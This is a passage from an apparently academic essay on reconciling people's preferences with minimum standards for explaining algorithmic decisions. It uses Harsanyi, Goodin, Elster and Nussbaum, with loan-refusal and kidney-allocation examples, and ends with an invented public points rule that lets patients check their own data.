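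Researchers could find out what applicants mean by an "honest" letter by showing all of them the same five letters and asking which are honest. They could then ask each applicant whether they mind if others receive a different kind of letter. Applicants who don't mind have different tastes, and the bank can offer them a choice. But if someone thinks that nobody should receive a certain letter, perhaps because it conceals the role of religion, they are making a moral claim about everyone.

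### Deferring to preferences

The simplest response to a disagreement is to give people what they say they want. Carroll and colleagues defend a version of this, which they call the "user-first" approach. They argue that companies now build most AI systems, and that ethical guidelines based on moral theory have done little to change how they do it. But people are more willing to use systems they see as ethical. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to find out which principles users prefer and build those in first. For a health system aimed at Western users, this would mean investing in safety and privacy and giving less priority to sustainability and solidarity.

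The approach gives companies a reason to act that doesn't depend on accepting a moral theory, and it stops experts from assuming that everyone shares their priorities.

However, the people who choose the values aren't always the people harmed by the choice. In the experiment, "solidarity" included respect for workers' rights and "sustainability" included protecting the natural environment. If users rank these last, the workers and the people who live near a polluting data centre have not agreed to that ranking. The commercial argument is also weak for refused loan applicants, since a bank earns nothing by pleasing people it won't lend to.

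Carroll and colleagues recognize other limits. People who say they value privacy often use services that put it at risk, and companies may advertise ethical features without building them. Even a company that wanted to follow the results couldn't tell whether users wanted explanations or public source code, because the experiment's description of transparency included both. Carroll and colleagues also suggest regulation and formal liability to serve the many users who cared only about responsibility, so in practice they don't rely on preferences alone.

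### Correcting preferences for missing information

Harsanyi wanted to respect people's preferences without treating their mistakes as binding. In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he defends *preference autonomy*, the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion of what is good for her. But he distinguishes her *manifest* preferences, which appear in her behaviour, from her *true* preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind.

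His later paper gives a medical example. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, but only medicine A works against his type. Ron wants to recover, so his *informed* preference is for A. Similarly, a loan applicant may decline to see her figures because she believes banks never make mistakes. If she wants the loan and her file contains a stranger's debt, her informed preference is probably to see the figures.

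This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism as long as the correction serves the person's own aim. A doctor who tells Ron about medicine A isn't replacing his goals with the doctor's. But Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are theoretical constructs, which nobody can observe directly. So an expert could attribute almost any preference to an applicant by claiming that she would agree if she understood.

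The best protection against this is to give people the facts and then ask what they prefer. In a study of refusal letters, someone who favours long letters and someone who favours short ones could choose the facts together, so that neither can steer the result. If 70% still prefer the short letter afterwards, the researchers can't claim that these people really want the long one. The researchers can still argue that the bank owes these people the long letter, but they need a reason other than what these people want.

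Asking people also has limits. Nobody can learn every relevant fact, and a person who has just received bad news may not be in a suitable state of mind to answer. An applicant's answer a week after the refusal may be a better guide than her answer on the day.

### Filtering out some preferences

Information doesn't correct every bad preference. Suppose that, even after learning all the facts, 15% of the bank's customers want it to stop explaining refusals to immigrants. A theory that counts only the satisfaction of desires would have to count theirs. Goodin points out in *Laundering preferences* (first published in 1986) that such a theory provides no way to distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging the same person's sadism. "Laundering" means filtering preferences before counting them.

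Harsanyi also proposes a filter. He would exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from any calculation of what is good for society, even if people would still hold them when fully informed. A person with such preferences still belongs to the moral community, and only this part of her personality is excluded. The bank can therefore ignore the 15% on this question and still consider what the same customers say about the length of its letters.

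Whoever operates the filter has a lot of power. A manager could describe a refused applicant's demand for reasons as resentment and discard it. Harsanyi offers no general rule for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and says that a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward. Until there is one, researchers should limit misuse of the filter by excluding a preference only if its aim is to make someone else worse off, having reviewers judge the answers without knowing who gave them, and publishing the results with and without the filter.

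### Preferences adapted to poor options

A harder problem arises when a preference results from having had few options rather than from ignorance or malice. Jon Elster's essay in the same collection as Harsanyi's begins with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If only preferences count, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. People form them without noticing, because it is unpleasant to keep wanting what they can't have. Someone whom banks have turned down for years without giving reasons may likewise stop wanting reasons, even though no bank tried to change her mind.

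Elster gives two signs that help identify adaptive preferences. The first is whether the person knows she could have chosen otherwise. If she does, her preference isn't adaptive. For example, an applicant isn't reacting to a lack of options if she knows the bank corrects errors and declines an explanation that is one click away. The second sign is whether her preference reverses when her options do. If she starts to value explanations at a bank that gives them and stops when she returns to one that doesn't, her preference follows her options. If she still wants them after returning, she has learned something. Researchers could look for these patterns by following customers who change banks.

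Adaptation also makes satisfaction ratings hard to interpret. Elster discusses a study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Better chances may have raised the soldiers' hopes too far, or allowed them to want something they had previously ruled out. For the same reasons, a bank that begins to explain its refusals may receive more complaints, but this would not show that applicants were better off without explanations.

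Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), arguing that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She defends a list of central capabilities that people should have even where many have preferred to deny them to women. In a longer text with the same title, she describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's life. Vasanti later left, came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity, and helped other women report abuse to the police. It would have been a mistake to treat her earlier acceptance as proof that nobody had wronged her.

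But the idea of adaptive preferences is easy to misuse. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of what makes a preference adaptive. Without one, an expert can apply the label to any preference she dislikes. One safeguard is to test the preferences she likes as well. Elster also describes the opposite of the fox's reaction, in which people want something because they can't have it. If applicants demand the bank's scoring rules and lose interest as soon as it publishes them, they may have wanted the rules because they were secret.

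Another safeguard is to add options. If the bank suspects that an applicant has given up on explanations, it can make one easy to get and show her that the bank corrects errors, without making her read anything. This avoids most of the paternalism, and her later choices will be better evidence of what she wants.

### Rights as floors, and who can waive them

Sen and Williams argue that it may be important to give a person a fair deal even if she doesn't specifically desire one. People under an oppressive regime, for example, may lack the courage or experience to desire freedom.

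This suggests treating some rights as *floors*, which preferences can't lower. A bank's floor might be that every refused applicant can learn the main reasons, see the figures the bank used and have a wrong figure corrected in time. Beyond that, the bank should follow applicants' preferences about the explanation's length, its tone and whether to use paper or a phone.

An ethical floor requires the bank to give each applicant a letter explaining its decision, but it doesn't require her to read it. She can also waive the letter in advance, because that choice concerns only her own case. A majority vote to abolish explanations would take them away from people who still want them. If 900 of 1,000 applicants don't want a letter, the bank may skip those 900, but it must still send one to each of the other 100.

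The majority's views do matter when providing explanations costs them money. If the remaining 100 explanations required a new computer system that raised everyone's interest payments, the majority could reasonably object to the expense. If a right has to come at a tolerable cost, as Vredenburgh holds, that objection might limit what the bank has to provide. But the fact that the majority don't want explanations themselves would not strengthen the objection.

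A waiver also has to be genuine. According to Goodin, people are comfortable letting others take risks if those others consent and their consent is fully voluntary, well informed and in line with their settled preferences. Consent given through a box that the bank has already ticked doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does consent given in return for a discount that only a desperate applicant would accept. The applicant should also be able to withdraw her waiver, since she may only later hear about the other woman with her name.

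Finally, she can't waive protections that serve other people. If auditors need the bank's records to detect discrimination, the bank must keep a record of why it refused her even if she never wants to see it.

### Revising the standard

Philosophers can be wrong about what the minimum ethical standards should be. If people still reject a standard when they have the facts, real options and time to think, its defenders should look for something they have missed. They shouldn't abandon the standard just because it is unpopular, but they have a reason to change it if critics show that it rests on a false premise or imposes a burden nobody had considered. Reflective equilibrium requires this mutual adjustment.

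Such revisions can also come from argument alone. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examines the view that medical AI must be explainable because people are owed reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests. It argues that the most plausible version of this view requires only reasons why society permits the AI system, and that a system nobody can explain could meet this requirement.

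The revision would allow a hospital to use an accurate but opaque system if it could publicly justify doing so. That seems right as a test of the system's legitimacy. But it would do little for a patient with the wrong blood type in her file, because even the best public justification of a system cannot show whether a clerk made a mistake. Lowering the standard for explaining the system therefore requires a separate standard for checking individual cases.

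### The kidney case

The conflict between preferences and standards is especially sharp for organ transplants. In the British citizens' juries, 33 of 36 jurors chose the most accurate, unexplained system for matching kidneys to patients. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Their own example is livers, but the argument applies to any organ that too few patients can have. It runs roughly as follows:

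1. A just allocation needs a fair procedure as well as good results.
2. A fair procedure is transparent, avoids unethical bias and allows people to hold someone accountable.
3. If nobody can explain how a system ranked the patients, nobody can check whether irrelevant characteristics influenced the ranking or trace responsibility for it.
4. An unexplainable system therefore makes the allocation procedurally unfair.

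Most countries have given priority for liver transplants to the patients most likely to die soon, using a score called MELD, which combines three blood measurements. The UK later introduced a system with 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to direct each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. Doctors can still look up the weight of each variable. Neural networks may predict outcomes better, but doctors can't see how much each variable contributed, or whether clinical variables are standing in for ethnicity or place of residence.

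The third premise is the weakest, because judging a system by its outcomes, as Taylor recommends, can reveal bias even when nobody can explain the model. But such audits can miss a bias against a small group, and they can't show why an individual patient came second.

Rueda and colleagues think that using opaque systems in hospitals may be justifiable in some circumstances, and they distinguish *prioritising* from *rationing*. If three livers are available for three compatible patients, the hospital is prioritising. Everyone gets a liver, and accuracy may matter more than explanation. If there are five patients, the hospital is rationing. Two go without, and it should weigh the lack of explanation more carefully. The distinction is useful but not sharp, because a patient placed later in the queue may die before her turn. The jurors' case is one of rationing, since kidneys are scarce too.

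Rueda and colleagues knew about the jury's votes. They recommend that hospitals monitor public preferences, mainly to avoid losing public trust, but add that a referendum can't settle an ethical dispute. They are right, but they undervalue the jurors, who also gave reasons, such as the harm and waste that failed transplants cause. Rueda and colleagues accept that such outcomes matter for justice, and that patients could also complain about a system that was explainable but less accurate.

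The responses discussed above lead to different recommendations:

| Response | What the hospital should do | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the vote | Use the unexplained system | 13 jurors still called an explanation important |
| Correct for information | Ask again, with realistic figures for accuracy and evidence about hidden bias | What to use in the meantime |
| Filter the preferences | Use the unexplained system, because a wish to avoid failed transplants isn't malicious | Whether some jurors had other motives |
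| Discount adaptive preferences | Ask people who have known hospitals that explain their allocations | Whether such people want more, or just something different |
| Treat rights as floors | Guarantee every patient certain explanations, then follow the vote among the systems that allow them | Whether the floor includes the reasons behind a prediction |
| Revise the standard | Give public reasons for using the system | How a patient finds a mistake in her own case |

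A minimum standard of explanation is the best starting point, because the patient who doesn't get the kidney has the most reason to ask for one, and 33 jurors can't waive her claim to an explanation. But the jurors' reasons count against requiring so much explanation that more transplants fail. The hospital should therefore find out how much it can explain without losing accuracy.

### Explaining the allocation without explaining the model

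Rueda and colleagues distinguish predictions from decisions. A model may predict how long a kidney will last in each patient, but the hospital still has to decide how much weight to give that prediction against other factors, such as how long each patient has waited. It can make that decision with a public rule that it can explain.

Here is an invented rule. Each patient gets one point for every month on the waiting list and five points for every year that the model expects the kidney to last:

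points = months waited + 5 × predicted years

Anna has waited 30 months, and the model predicts 12 years, so she has 30 + 60 = 90 points. Ben has waited 50 months, and the model predicts 9 years, so he has 50 + 45 = 95 points and gets the kidney. The hospital can tell Anna that she needed more than 95 points, how it calculated her 90, and which medical facts it gave the model. It doesn't have to reveal anything else about Ben.

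This explanation lets her find a mistake. Suppose her file wrongly says she has diabetes, and the model predicts 14 years once a doctor corrects the entry. She should have had 30 + 70 = 100 points and received the kidney. She can show this without knowing how the model works, as long as the hospital reruns it. Ben may already have the kidney by then, so the hospital should show patients their data while they wait.

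The rule also gives the public a better question to answer, which is whether a longer-lasting transplant should outweigh a longer wait. Jurors can discuss this moral question without understanding neural networks. If each predicted year counted for 10 points instead of 5, Anna would have 150 points and Ben 140, and she would get the kidney even with the wrong entry.

The hospital still can't explain why the model predicts 12 years for Anna. If the model underestimates how long kidneys last in patients from her ethnic group by two years, each of them unfairly loses 10 points. The hospital would have to compare how long kidneys were predicted to last with how long they did last in each group, and correct the model or stop using it if the two differed. It could also run a readable model alongside the opaque one and have a doctor review any case in which their predictions differ widely.

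Rueda and colleagues recommend that patients be able to get, on request, an explanation of why the institution uses the system, which ethical considerations guided its design and training, and which criteria govern the allocation. Offering this on request works well because patients want different amounts of detail, and those who find it distressing can decline it without affecting anyone else. But the hospital should publish the allocation rule whether or not anyone asks, because patients can't request a review under a rule they have never heard of.

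A new jury could test whether this arrangement resolves the conflict. Jurors would choose among three options: the unexplained system alone; the same system with the public rule, data checks and audits; and a readable system that causes 1, 3 or 10 more failed transplants in every 100. Witnesses would include a patient who received a kidney and one the system passed over. If most jurors chose the system with the added safeguards, the earlier vote was probably for accuracy rather than against explanations. Some people would still object that a patient who may die is owed the reasons behind the prediction itself. They would have to say how many more failed transplants they would accept to provide those reasons, and justify that number to the patients whose transplants would fail.
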